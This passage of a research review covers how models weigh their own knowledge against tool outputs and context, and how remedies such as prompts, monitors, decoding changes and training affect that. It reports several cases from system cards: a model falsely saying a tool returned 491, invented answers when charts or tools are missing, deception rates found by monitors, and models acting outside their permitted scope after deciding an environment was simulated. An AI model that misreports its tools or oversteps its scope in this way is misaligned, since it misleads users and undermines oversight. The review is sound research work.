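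| Model | Correct on usual color, ordinary picture | Correct on usual color, recolored picture | Switched toward the picture | Switched toward the usual color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 84.2 | 37.9 | 89.9 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 87.1 | 47.5 | 93.6 | 56.8 |
| Janus-Pro | 84.5 | 43.3 | 94.0 | 46.3 |

Steering toward the picture worked better in all three models, and the same was true for size (67–86%, against 28–52%). These rates cover only inputs the model originally got wrong, so the two directions may involve different pictures.

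Golovanevsky and colleagues also converted the state into word scores after every layer. For questions about the usual color, they describe that color scoring higher at first and the pictured color overtaking it in the later layers. However, the lead changed in most of the color examples only for LLaVA-Next (58%), compared with 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro.

### Which heads let a model name the usual color

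Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, searched for the parts responsible, using 467 of the dataset's recolored objects and five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. For each object, they asked two questions, such as "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" When the picture was recolored, the models answered the second question correctly in only 17.7–55.7% of cases. The researchers analyzed only the objects for which a model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 per model.

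They took a head's output from the run with one question and inserted it into the run with the other. If Δ is the score of the usual color minus the score of the pictured one, the effect of the swap is

R = (Δ after the swap − Δ before it) / (Δ in the other run − Δ before the swap)

For example, suppose Δ is 4 when the question is about the usual color and −6 when it is about the picture. If inserting one head's output from the second run into the first lowers Δ from 4 to −1, then R is −5 / −10, or 0.5, so that head accounts for half of the difference between the runs.

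In each model, between 8 and 24 heads had a large effect in both directions. Switching them all off changed 68–96% of the correct answers about the usual color to the pictured color, but reversed at most 7.5% of the correct answers about the picture. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models follow the picture by default and name the usual color only when a few heads override it.

The way the researchers chose the heads may partly explain this asymmetry. Both runs used the same picture, so a head that passed on the picture's color regardless of the question would not have stood out. In a second analysis, they kept the question the same and compared the ordinary picture with the recolored one. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed when they switched off the heads selected in each way.

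| Model | Heads chosen by changing the question: usual-color answers | Same heads: pictured-color answers | Heads chosen by changing the picture: usual-color answers | Same heads: pictured-color answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

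With the second selection, three of the five models lost more answers about the picture than about the usual color. The paper emphasizes that these losses are smaller than the 68–96% in the main analysis, which supports the idea that answers about the picture are more robust. But in some models those answers also depend on particular heads.

The effect was spread over many heads in some models and concentrated in others. In PaliGemma 3B, one head changed 58.7% of the usual-color answers. In Qwen-VL 7B, no single head changed more than 9.4%, but 21 together changed 68.4%. Testing one head at a time could therefore miss a mechanism spread over many heads, which may have happened with Llama 3.1 8B in the text experiments.

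The researchers repeated the search on a small set of odd pictures, such as a snowplow clearing sand, and found most of the same heads, so the heads were not limited to color. Switching off the heads found in this second search changed 38–59% of answers about what is usual and 4–14% of answers about the picture. These figures come from only 17 to 33 pictures per model.

In the main test, the question asks for the prior answer, so a model that says "red" when shown a blue strawberry is correct, and switching off the heads makes it worse at the task. In *CounterCount*, by contrast, models wrongly gave the usual number of ears or legs when asked about the picture. The default that Lietzow and colleagues describe evidently doesn't prevent that error, perhaps because a color is easier to see than a missing leg. Switching off the same heads while a model counts the ears of a four-eared rabbit would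 show whether they contribute to the error.

### From one word to an agent's run

The text models in these experiments range from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama2-13B, and the vision-language models have at most 10 billion parameters. The difference between Pythia and Llama 3.1 shows that a result can be weaker in one model than in another of similar size, so much larger models may not contain the same few heads.

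The experiments also reduce the outcome to two competing words and compare their scores at a single token. Like the memorization ratio, this comparison misses answers that report both values. It also misses cases where the model decides to search again or to test the program that produced a suspicious number.

By the time an agent answers, the competition may be between two values already in its context, one recalled from memory and one returned by a tool. The two Qwen3 models that Yang and colleagues studied often wrote the correct value in their reasoning before reporting the interpreter's false one. Once both values are in the text, the model can copy either, as GPT-2 XL apparently did with two statements about a capital. Removing the agent's memory heads at that stage might change nothing, because the agent recalled the value many tokens earlier.

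Finally, a part of the network that can switch the answer may not be the reason the model chose the original one. Suppose a model accepts a calculator's result because the prompt describes the calculator as accurate. Switching off the heads that copy the result would change the answer, but those heads might copy any number in that position, however the prompt describes its source. The direction that Minder and colleagues found is a better candidate for a signal that reflects judgments about reliability. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same calculator output in two prompts, one describing the calculator as right 99% of the time and the other 50%. If the value along the direction changes with the description, and holding that value fixed stops the answer from depending on the description, the direction is part of how the model takes reliability into account.

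## Reports on released systems

Researchers have studied the competition between answers mostly in small, open models. Developers of commercial models can examine their own products in the same way, and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which the model misreported a tool's output because it already had a better answer.

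### A correct answer credited to a faulty tool

Anthropic ran automated audits of Opus 4.6, in which another model set up situations and scored how Opus 4.6 behaved. When a tool returned something wrong or surprising, Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported it, typically by stating that the tool had returned the expected result. In one audit, a tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 stated that the tool had returned 491.

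The model was right about the problem but wrong about the tool. These are separate questions, as three possible messages to the user show:

| Message | Answer to the problem | Account of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 491. The tool returned 492, so it may be faulty." | Correct | True |
| "The tool returned 491." | Correct | False |
| "The tool returned 492, so the answer is 492." | Wrong | True |

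Opus 4.6 avoided wrongly accepting 492 as the answer. But although a model can reasonably doubt that answer, it has no reason to doubt that the tool returned 492, because the number is in its input.

A user who reads the false report will think the model and the tool agree, and won't know the tool needs fixing. The tool's next error may be on a problem the model can't solve alone. If the tool had been right and the model wrong, the same behavior would have given the user a wrong number that a program appeared to confirm.

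### Tracing the answer

Anthropic began looking for a motive because it had found features related to bugs and deception in its first analysis of the run. A feature is a pattern in a network's internal state that tends to appear when the text involves a particular concept. To find features, researchers train a second network to represent the state as a combination of a few patterns from a large collection.

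The researchers then computed an attribution graph, which traces how features contributed to one particular output. Its nodes are features active at particular tokens, and its links estimate how strongly each feature promoted another feature or the output itself. Following the links backward from "491" showed two routes to an answer:

- **From the tool return:** an "ends in 92" feature was active on the 492 and promoted the wrong answer.
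- **From the question:** the model had already worked out 491 while reading the user's description of the program, before it called the tool. An "ends in 91" feature was active there, and attention carried this earlier result forward when the model wrote its report.

The route from the question determined the model's answer. Because the model had apparently taken the number from the wrong place in its input, Anthropic judged the cause to be more benign than an intention to deceive.

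Features for deception and false information became active, but on tokens after the model had written 491. The model produces tokens in order, so this later activity can't have caused the number. The model may have registered the discrepancy once the false statement was in the text.

Two other tests support that reading. Anthropic had trained a copy of the model to describe internal states in words, and one of its descriptions for the token after "491" was "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." The researchers also had the model write the user's next message, and its replies included "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

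These tests are weaker evidence than the graph. The trained copy writes free text and can embellish, and users also ask "are you sure?" about correct statements. Anthropic reports no comparison with runs in which the model reported the tool's output accurately. If the interpretation is right, the behavior is only partly benign, because a model that registers that a statement is false could correct it in the next sentence. Anthropic found no evidence that the behavior spreads to other kinds of deception, but calls such a spread a theoretical concern.

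The graph is an estimate for a single run. A stronger test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and check whether the model then reports 492.

A model can have such an early answer only if it can solve the problem without writing out the steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can do far more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models. More capable models may therefore have their own answer ready more often when a tool output arrives, although this doesn't mean they misreport the output more often.

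### A memorized answer against correct working

Opus 4.6 also showed a conflict that involved no tool at all. During training, Anthropic saw cases of what it calls answer thrashing, in which the model's reasoning switched back and forth between two answers. In the published example, the model had to find the area *S* of a triangle and reached

−½S = −12

Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24. The model worked this out repeatedly but kept writing 48, and commented, "I keep writing 48 by accident." In its final message, it derived 24 correctly and then gave the area as 48.

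The cause was probably a wrong answer key. In this kind of training, software rewards the model when its answer matches a stored label, and the label for this problem was 48. The reward made 48 more likely regardless of the model's reasoning. An attribution graph supports this explanation because it traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem.

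In both cases, the model ended up giving the answer it had before it saw any other evidence. That answer was correct in the faulty tool case, where the later evidence was false, but wrong in the triangle case, where the model's later working was correct. The same tendency to return to an early answer can therefore protect a model from a bad tool and also make it ignore its own sound reasoning.

Anthropic often saw answer thrashing on problems with wrong labels. It didn't see this kind of distressed reasoning in ordinary trial use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training. A feature for panic and anxiety was active in these episodes and in about 0.5% of training episodes overall. The feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress, so the 0.5% figure isn't the rate of answer thrashing.

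### Broken tools and missing images

OpenAI has tested whether its models admit that they lack information, or answer as if they had it, when a tool fails completely or an image is missing. These tests do not give the model a false value to accept.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a browsing test with broken tools, a version of CharXiv (a set of questions about charts) with all the images removed, and coding tasks with an obstacle that the agent can't overcome, such as missing network access. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, reports similar tests for GPT-5.2. The table shows the share of responses from the reasoning version of each model that counted as failures.

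| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Missing chart | 87% | 9% | | |
| Missing chart, strict answer format | | | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient answer format | | | 34.1% | 54% |
| Impossible coding task | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |

The first two columns come from the earlier card and the last two from the later one. The two pairs of columns aren't fully comparable because the earlier card counts responses that a grader classified as deceptive, while the later one describes the chart test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer.

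GPT-5's large improvement over o3 may be partly because OpenAI had trained it on tasks with disabled tools and missing inputs, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable and badly posed questions, where GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have declined and o3 declined 44%.

The result for missing charts then got much worse in GPT-5.2. OpenAI attributes this partly to prompts with strict format requirements, such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to mention that the image is missing. Strict formats made almost no difference to GPT-5.1 but added about 35 percentage points to GPT-5.2's failure rate, which suggests that GPT-5.2 followed formatting instructions more rigidly. Formatting can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 when the format was lenient.

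This failure matters for automated work because a program that extracts data from charts often prompts the model for only a number. If an upload fails, an invented number could go into a spreadsheet without a warning.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks that would normally require a search, but made the search tool unavailable. The model failed if its final message didn't acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks chosen to encourage false claims about completed work, tool access or checks, Sol made misleading statements four times as often. These ratios show progress but not how reliable Astra is, because a tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions its products include to discourage such behavior.

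Kraishan found that agents miss plausible wrong values much more often than error messages, so a good score on broken tools doesn't show that a model would handle the 492 correctly.

### Disbelief in real events

Released models also encounter real events that happened after their training data ended. Anthropic says the public web data used to train Opus 4.6 ended in May 2025, but the model came out in February 2026, so it could have learned little from that data about the nine months before its release.

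The model would have no memory of an event from that period whether or not it happened, so its lack of memory isn't evidence against one that a user mentions. A model without search should say that the event may be too recent for it to know about. If it denies the event instead, it is making a mistake, but it hasn't rejected a tool return, because it hasn't received one. A model that searches, finds reliable reports and still denies the event has wrongly rejected a tool return.

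Two unverified press accounts show why it matters whether a model had search results when it disputed a fact. In November 2025, Gemini 3 reportedly disputed what year it was until a user switched on search. If that is accurate, the model had no search results during the dispute and accepted them once it did. In January 2026, ChatGPT reportedly denied that Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, had been captured. That would be a wrong rejection only if ChatGPT had search results reporting the capture.

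A model can also accept what its tools return but decide that the situation is artificial. In one task that required a database nobody had set up, Opus 4.6 found the database nearly empty and reasoned, "Maybe this is a test scenario". Anthropic reports that the model sometimes raises this possibility when it is stuck and believes that the problem is impossible or the environment is broken. This suspicion is often reasonable, because models encounter many artificial environments during training and testing.

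A model's suspicion that its environment is simulated is dangerous when it is wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, evaluated Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks, and the Astra card includes its findings. The institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. OpenAI reports that Astra often considered whether the test environment was simulated and sometimes identified real inaccuracies in it. The institute couldn't tell how much this influenced Astra's actions.

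OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks recorded at the company, using a language model to imitate the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays. The rate was 0.76% in the original runs, but several different models produced those, so the difference doesn't show how much of Astra's suspicion came from the imitation tools. The original runs were real work, so most of the suspicions in them were presumably mistaken.

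### From single cases to rates

The 491 case shows that a released model can misreport a tool return, but not how often this happens, because auditors look for unusual behavior and Anthropic chose one example to study in depth. Users also select strange conversations to publish. If a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and makes an error in one of every 100,000, users will still see about 100 examples daily.

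To estimate how often its models are deceptive, OpenAI has a model read the written reasoning behind large samples of real responses and flag deception. OpenAI reports that this monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a labeled set of conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. In a later comparison, OpenAI found rates of 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2. The totals include lies about what tools returned or which tools the model ran, but also invented citations, overconfident answers and other faults, so false reports about tools make up only part of them.

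GPT-5.2's production rate fell while its results on missing charts got worse. These can both happen if missing images are rare in ordinary use. A low overall rate can hide a high failure rate in an uncommon situation.

For later models, OpenAI estimated rates before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the company took past conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labeled the results automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some rates were higher than GPT-5.4's and others were lower. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI thinks the removal of identifying details may have partly caused this. The method is also somewhat biased, since GPT-5.4's rewritten replies gave different rates from its actual ones.

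Monitors that depend on written reasoning could miss a case like the 491. The model computed that number while reading the question, so any conflict might not appear in its reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning does. But a misquoted tool return is easier to catch than most kinds of deception, because a monitor can compare the return with the final message. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads both, along with the reasoning.

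## Trials of ways to improve the handling of conflicts

A monitor that compares tool outputs with final messages can catch a misquoted number, but only after the agent has written it. To prevent such errors, researchers have tried changing the agent's instructions, the text of the tool's output, how software picks tokens from the model's predictions, and the network itself.

Whether a remedy is worth using depends on its effect on both kinds of error and on how often the tools are wrong. Suppose a remedy prevents *g* errors per 100 false returns and causes *l* new errors per 100 correct ones. If *s* is the share of returns that are false, the remedy does more good than harm when

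s > l / (g + l)

This formula gives the threshold of about a quarter for the percentile method in *ClashEval*.

### Instructions to compare, verify or disclose

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. The first was to compare the tool's output with prior knowledge and the terms of the task. The second was to respond to any conflict by running one substantially different check, such as a search aimed at another source or a different calculation. The third was to state the competing claims in the reply and explain the choice. The table gives, in percent, average accuracy when the tools returned correct results and average adoption when they returned plausible false ones.

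| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Search: adoption | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Interpreter: accuracy | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Interpreter: adoption | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

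The instruction to verify had the best balance, since it lowered adoption of false answers for all three tools and barely reduced accuracy. The instruction to compare lowered adoption more for search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents less accurate when those tools were right. On questions where the agent saw the false answer both with and without the instruction to compare, the instruction lowered adoption of false search answers by 5.3 points, and it lowered accuracy with correct results by 3.3 points. It would therefore improve overall accuracy only if more than about 38% of search results were false. The true threshold is probably higher, because an agent that rejects the planted answer may still give another wrong one.

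Nearly all of the lost accuracy in search came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. It encountered the planted answer in 90% of its runs without the instruction but in only 49% with it. The instruction was meant to make the model weigh its evidence, but it probably led the model to answer many questions without a useful search. If the model skipped the search in a little under half of its runs and did as well on those as it does without tools (42.3%), its accuracy would be about 68%, close to the observed 71.5%.

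The effects also differed between models. For the interpreter, the instruction to compare cut GPT-5.4-mini's adoption from 48.8% to 23.7%, but GPT-5.4-nano's only from 60.4% to 53.3%. The instruction to verify had a larger effect on nano, lowering its adoption to 31.3% and mini's to 41.3%. Developers would have to test the wording on their own model.

The experiment was a hard test of verification, because further calls to the same tool also returned false results. Verification would probably help more if the agent had an accurate second source. Similarly, cropping or enlarging an image helps an agent only if it adds information that the model then uses.

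The instruction to disclose hardly changed how often models adopted the interpreter's errors, which isn't surprising, since the instruction was about reporting. It raised Muse-Glimmer-30B's adoption of the sub-agent's false claims from 49.9% to 61.5%. Sun and colleagues added a similar paragraph to the system prompt, which made agents report conflicts far more often but also lowered their accuracy.

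### Reliability labels

A search provider could also tell the agent how reliable each result is. Yang and colleagues labeled every false search result and told the agents to take the label into account. Average adoption of the false results was 75.4% with no label, 74.9% with the label "high" and 70.3% with "low". Numerical labels had less effect, with adoption at 73.7% for a reliability of 0.95 and 71.5% for 0.10. No label had a statistically significant average effect when the agents were not told to consider it.

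A result that is right one time in ten should rarely displace a firm answer, so these agents reacted far too weakly to the label. However, all the results in a run had the same label, so the agents' only alternative was their own memory. This may also explain why the label "Reuters" lowered adoption about as much as "Reddit" (to 72.2% and 72.0%), whereas the models Schuster and colleagues tested preferred newspapers to social media when the two disagreed.

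Yang and colleagues attached the labels only to false results, so the trial didn't test whether a "low" label would also make agents reject correct results. A provider would sometimes give correct results that label by mistake.

### Tool outputs that leave out their limits

Some misleading tool outputs come from the formatter, the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for the model. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. When a user asked for records from 1920, one tool fetched at most 20 and its output began "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. Another tool's output included "Searched the FULL text", although the tool had read only the first million characters.

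Jeffries built 40 cases from four such defects and wrote a repaired output for each case. Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered every case five times with the defective output and five times with the repaired one, for a total of 1,200 runs. The table shows how often their answers contained a claim that was false or couldn't be supported by the evidence, in the 32 cases not used to adjust the grading.

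| What the original output left out | Original output | Repaired output |
|---|---|---|
| How much text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| How many documents matched in total | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Whether a number identified a document or a scanned page | 100% | 94% |

The first three repairs reduced unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points, far more than any instruction did in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. But the agents in these cases had no prior knowledge of the archive that could have led them to reject the original output. Such repairs make misleading outputs rarer, which is often easier than teaching an agent to handle them.

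The repaired texts also contained more than the missing facts. One included an instruction not to tell the user that a search term was absent from the document, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the information from that of the instruction. It also didn't test whether agents would become too cautious if a tool attached similar warnings to complete results.

The fourth repair, which marked document numbers as such in the output, failed. Users asked for the number of a scanned page, but the output contained only a document number. Despite the marking, the agents usually presented it as the page number, and only 7 of 120 answers correctly said that the output contained no page number. The mistake is easy to miss because nearly every document number in this archive is also the valid number of an unrelated page. Jeffries recommends that the software itself check which kind of number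 it has received.

A second model that checks the agent's answer against the tool output can't make up for a bad formatter. For the first three defects, Jeffries gave three such verifiers 30 false answers. In all 90 checks, they accepted the answer when shown the original output and rejected it when shown the repaired one. In another test, verifiers checked false answers that agents had written from the original outputs. They accepted 96% when asked whether the output supported the answer, and 61% when they were also given the missing facts. They rejected every answer only when they had those facts and were asked whether the answer was correct.

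### Monitors that check each result

A repaired formatter can disclose only what the tool's code detects, so it wouldn't reveal that a price in the database is negative or that a web page is an old error message. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) uses a separate program, called a monitor, to look for such faults. The monitor learns rules from runs without faults, for instance that a price is always positive, that an order status comes from a fixed list, or that one date never precedes another. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result in place and adds a note, which the agent may ignore. The note names the problem and lists other tools the agent could try.

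On 80 difficult workflows with planted faults, four models completed 10.9% of their runs without the monitor and 28.1% with it. Adding the monitor turned 62 failed runs into successes and 7 successes into failures. The prompts in both conditions already included an instruction to inspect unexpected outputs, so this general advice wasn't enough.

The gain seems to have come more from the list of alternative tools than from the diagnosis of what was wrong. When the researchers removed the list from the note, agents did no better than without a monitor, and restoring it raised completion by 11.4 points. A general warning worked about as well as a precise diagnosis, although the test could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more.

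Panthi and Abdelfattah found that warning the agent only when the monitor detected a fault, rather than after every result, reduced the number of warnings from about 600 to between 80 and 91 per model, with no measurable loss of completed tasks. Making the agent verify every result with another tool call would also be a simpler rule than using the monitor, but it would add a call even when nothing was wrong. In a separate comparison, the monitor raised completion by 15 points and costs by 7%, while a second model that reviewed each planned tool call raised completion by 3.75 points and costs by 498%.

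Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested the monitor on 114 pairs of fault-free runs. Agents completed 74 with the monitor and 74 without it, though five succeeded only with it and five only without it. The monitor issued 16 false warnings. Their average effect on the completion rate is therefore close to zero, but this estimate is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. The researchers calculate from the least favorable ends of their intervals that the monitor is sure to help only if at least 32% of tasks contain a fault.

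The monitor also detects only errors that break one of its rules. In a test using faults modeled on real incidents, it caught 83% of the faults involving structured values but only 22% of those hidden inside plausible text. It would probably miss a search result that names the wrong chancellor, because "Olaf Scholz" is a normal value.

### Context-aware decoding

A developer with access to a model's output probabilities can change how much the context affects each token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding for models that ignore the documents they receive. In their example, a document lists Argentina's three World Cup wins, but the model still answers "Two". The method runs the model with and without the document and picks the next token from

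p_new(y) ∝ p(y | c, x) × [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^α

Here *y* is a possible next token, *x* the question and *c* the document. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The fraction measures how much the document raised the probability of a token, and α sets how strongly to amplify that change. With α = 0, the formula gives ordinary decoding.

Suppose the document moves the model toward the right answer, but not far enough. With α = 1, the calculation for two candidate answers is:

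| Candidate | Without document | With document | Product before rescaling | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.4 | 20% |
| Three | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6 | 80% |

The model now gives the correct answer. But the probabilities could be exactly the same if the answers were "Paris" and "Lyon" instead of "Two" and "Three", and the document falsely stated that Lyon is the capital of France. The method would then turn a correct answer into a false one.

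In terms of Bayes' rule, the document multiplied the odds of its answer by six, from 1 to 9 to 2 to 3. Context-aware decoding multiplies them by six again, to 4 to 1, as if a second, independent document had contained the same claim. This is a reasonable correction for a model that gives documents too little weight, but when a document is wrong, it makes matters worse for a model that already gives them enough.

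The original trial couldn't reveal this harm. One of its tests used documents altered by entity substitution and counted the substitute as the right answer. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%, so it accepted false statements nearly four times as often. Its accuracy on unaltered documents rose from 23.8% to 34.0%, a real improvement. The method also made summaries more consistent with their articles, which is desirable because a summary should match its article even if the article is wrong.

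### Adjusting reliance case by case

In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for both errors. They first established the prior knowledge of each of four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, then gave each model correct and false documents. The results below are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over the four models.

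| Method | Prior answer false, document correct | Prior answer correct, document false | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 81.7 | 3.1 | 81.8 |
| Context-aware decoding | 46.0 | 0.4 | 38.8 |
| AdaCAD | 77.3 | 2.0 | 76.8 |
| Adaptive Regime Routing | 83.3 | 22.1 | 85.2 |

With ordinary decoding, the models already followed almost every false document, so context-aware decoding could add little. It made answers worse even when the document was correct, because amplifying the difference the document makes to the model's predictions also distorts where an answer ends. Llama 3 kept copying text after it had given the answer, while Qwen2.5 shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Shi and colleagues may have seen gains on correct documents because their older models relied less on the documents.

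AdaCAD varies the strength of the amplification with the size of the disagreement. The method in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) first predicts whether there is a conflict and uses ordinary decoding if there isn't. Both can limit side effects when the sources agree, and *CC-VQA* (2026) describes AdaCAD as robust with and without conflicts. But neither method moves the model back toward its prior answer, so they don't help when the document is wrong.

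Jiang and colleagues therefore let the adjustment go either way. Their method, Adaptive Regime Routing, uses

q(y) ∝ p(y | x)^(1 − τ) × p(y | c, x)^τ

The model ignores the document at τ = 0 and decodes as usual at τ = 1. Context-aware decoding always uses τ = 1 + α. The new method instead sets τ at each token by comparing the model's top probability with and without the document. It sets τ above 1 if the document raises that probability and below 1 if the document lowers it. It moves τ further from 1 when the model's probabilities with and without the document differ more.

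In the Lyon example, the top probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so the method shifts toward memory and raises "Paris" from 60% to about 64%. In the Argentina example, the numbers are the same, so the method also raises the outdated answer "Two" to about 64%. The method uses confidence as a measure of accuracy, so it fails whenever a model is confidently wrong.

On average, though, the new method helped. Three of the four models corrected 2 to 4 percentage points fewer of their own mistakes but resisted 15 to 17 points more of the false documents. By the formula above, this trade is a net gain for those models if more than about 13–20% of conflicts come from false documents. The method can lower accuracy where documents are trustworthy. On Natural Questions, where the document was always right, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 48.4%. Even with the new method, the models failed to give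 the correct answer for 67–84% of the false documents.

*Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) instead proposes a way to continuously adjust how much a model relies on context, since the quality of documents varies between applications. Someone still has to choose the setting. All of these decoding methods need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

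### Training

Most chat models have gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that, in all three model families it tested, the tuned models followed short false statements in the prompt much less often than the untuned versions did, although one might expect tuning to make models rely more on the prompt. When a coherent passage supported the false claim, the difference nearly vanished, and both versions followed the claim 88–100% of the time. Instruction tuning thus seems to protect mainly against short, unsupported false statements, which models already resist best. These tests used only false contexts, so the tuned models might also reject more short statements that are true.

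Yang and colleagues trained three models specifically to handle false search results, using four methods:

- **Imitation:** the model learns to reproduce 194 successful runs in which the search results were correct.
- **Imitation with recovery:** the training data also includes 64 runs in which an agent resisted a false result.
- **Preference training:** the model sees 327 pairs of replies to the same false result and learns to prefer the one that resists it.
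- **Reinforcement learning:** the model receives a reward for correct answers to 452 questions, each with correct and with false results.

The table shows the changes in percentage points. "Accuracy" refers to runs with correct search results and "adoption" to runs with plausible false ones.

| Training | Qwen3-30B: accuracy | Qwen3-30B: adoption | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy | GPT-OSS-20B: adoption | Gemma-4-31B: accuracy | Gemma-4-31B: adoption |
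|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −1.2 | −1.2 | −11.0 | +12.1 | −7.2 | −6.1 |
| Imitation with recovery | −2.2 | −4.5 | −8.9 | +9.7 | −3.6 | +4.4 |
| Preference training | −1.7 | −4.8 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.7 | −2.5 | +0.2 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +0.8 |

Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models, and the reduction was statistically significant only for Qwen3-30B. Imitation training made GPT-OSS-20B worse on both measures. All the imitation examples came from a Qwen model, and copying a different model's habits may have hurt GPT-OSS's performance. Training on examples with correct tool results also rewards an agent for always following its tool, much as T5 models learned to copy when their training passages nearly always contained the answer.

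Reinforcement learning had the most suitable goal, since it rewarded correct answers whether the tool results were true or false, but it barely changed the models. One reason could be that this method learns by comparing answers to the same prompt, and this trial used four per prompt. If all four repeat the false result, there is no better answer to reinforce. If a model adopts the false result 80% of the time on a given question, all four answers would repeat it about 41% of the time.

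A fifth method clearly made the model worse. Yang and colleagues trained Gemma-4-12B to match a teacher model's probabilities after true and false search results. Gemma's accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and its adoption rate rose slightly. The trained versions also encountered the planted answers much less often, which suggests that they searched less often or less effectively, as Qwen3-30B did when told to compare.

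These small trials used a few hundred examples and trained small sets of added weights instead of retraining the full model. They show that standard methods don't easily make models resist false results, but they provide little evidence of what a developer could achieve with far more data.

### Probes and steering

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs in models' internal states that a result was false. They recorded these states in three models just after the interpreter returned its first result, using only runs in which the agent went on to accept the number. They then used simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true results from false ones. Given one run with a true result and one with a false result, the probes gave the false one the higher score in 99.3–100% of cases.

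The models' internal states therefore differed even when their answers were the same. The probe might have picked up a surface feature, such as an unexpected minus sign, so this difference doesn't show that the models represented the result as wrong. The test also covered only arithmetic, where a model can estimate the answer itself. A false name in a search result might not produce a similar difference in the model's internal state.

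If this difference influences the answer, increasing it should make the model reject more false results. The researchers averaged the difference between the model's states after false and true results, then added a multiple of that average to its states as it continued writing. They tested this on 100 new problems.

| Model and strength | Adoption of false results | Accuracy with false results | Accuracy with correct results |
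|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, none | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, 0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, 1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, none | 46% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 0.25 | 42% | 29% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 1 | 31% | 27% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B, none | 28% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, 0.25 | 25% | 7% | 99% |
| Gemma-4-31B, 1 | 23% | 10% | 24% |

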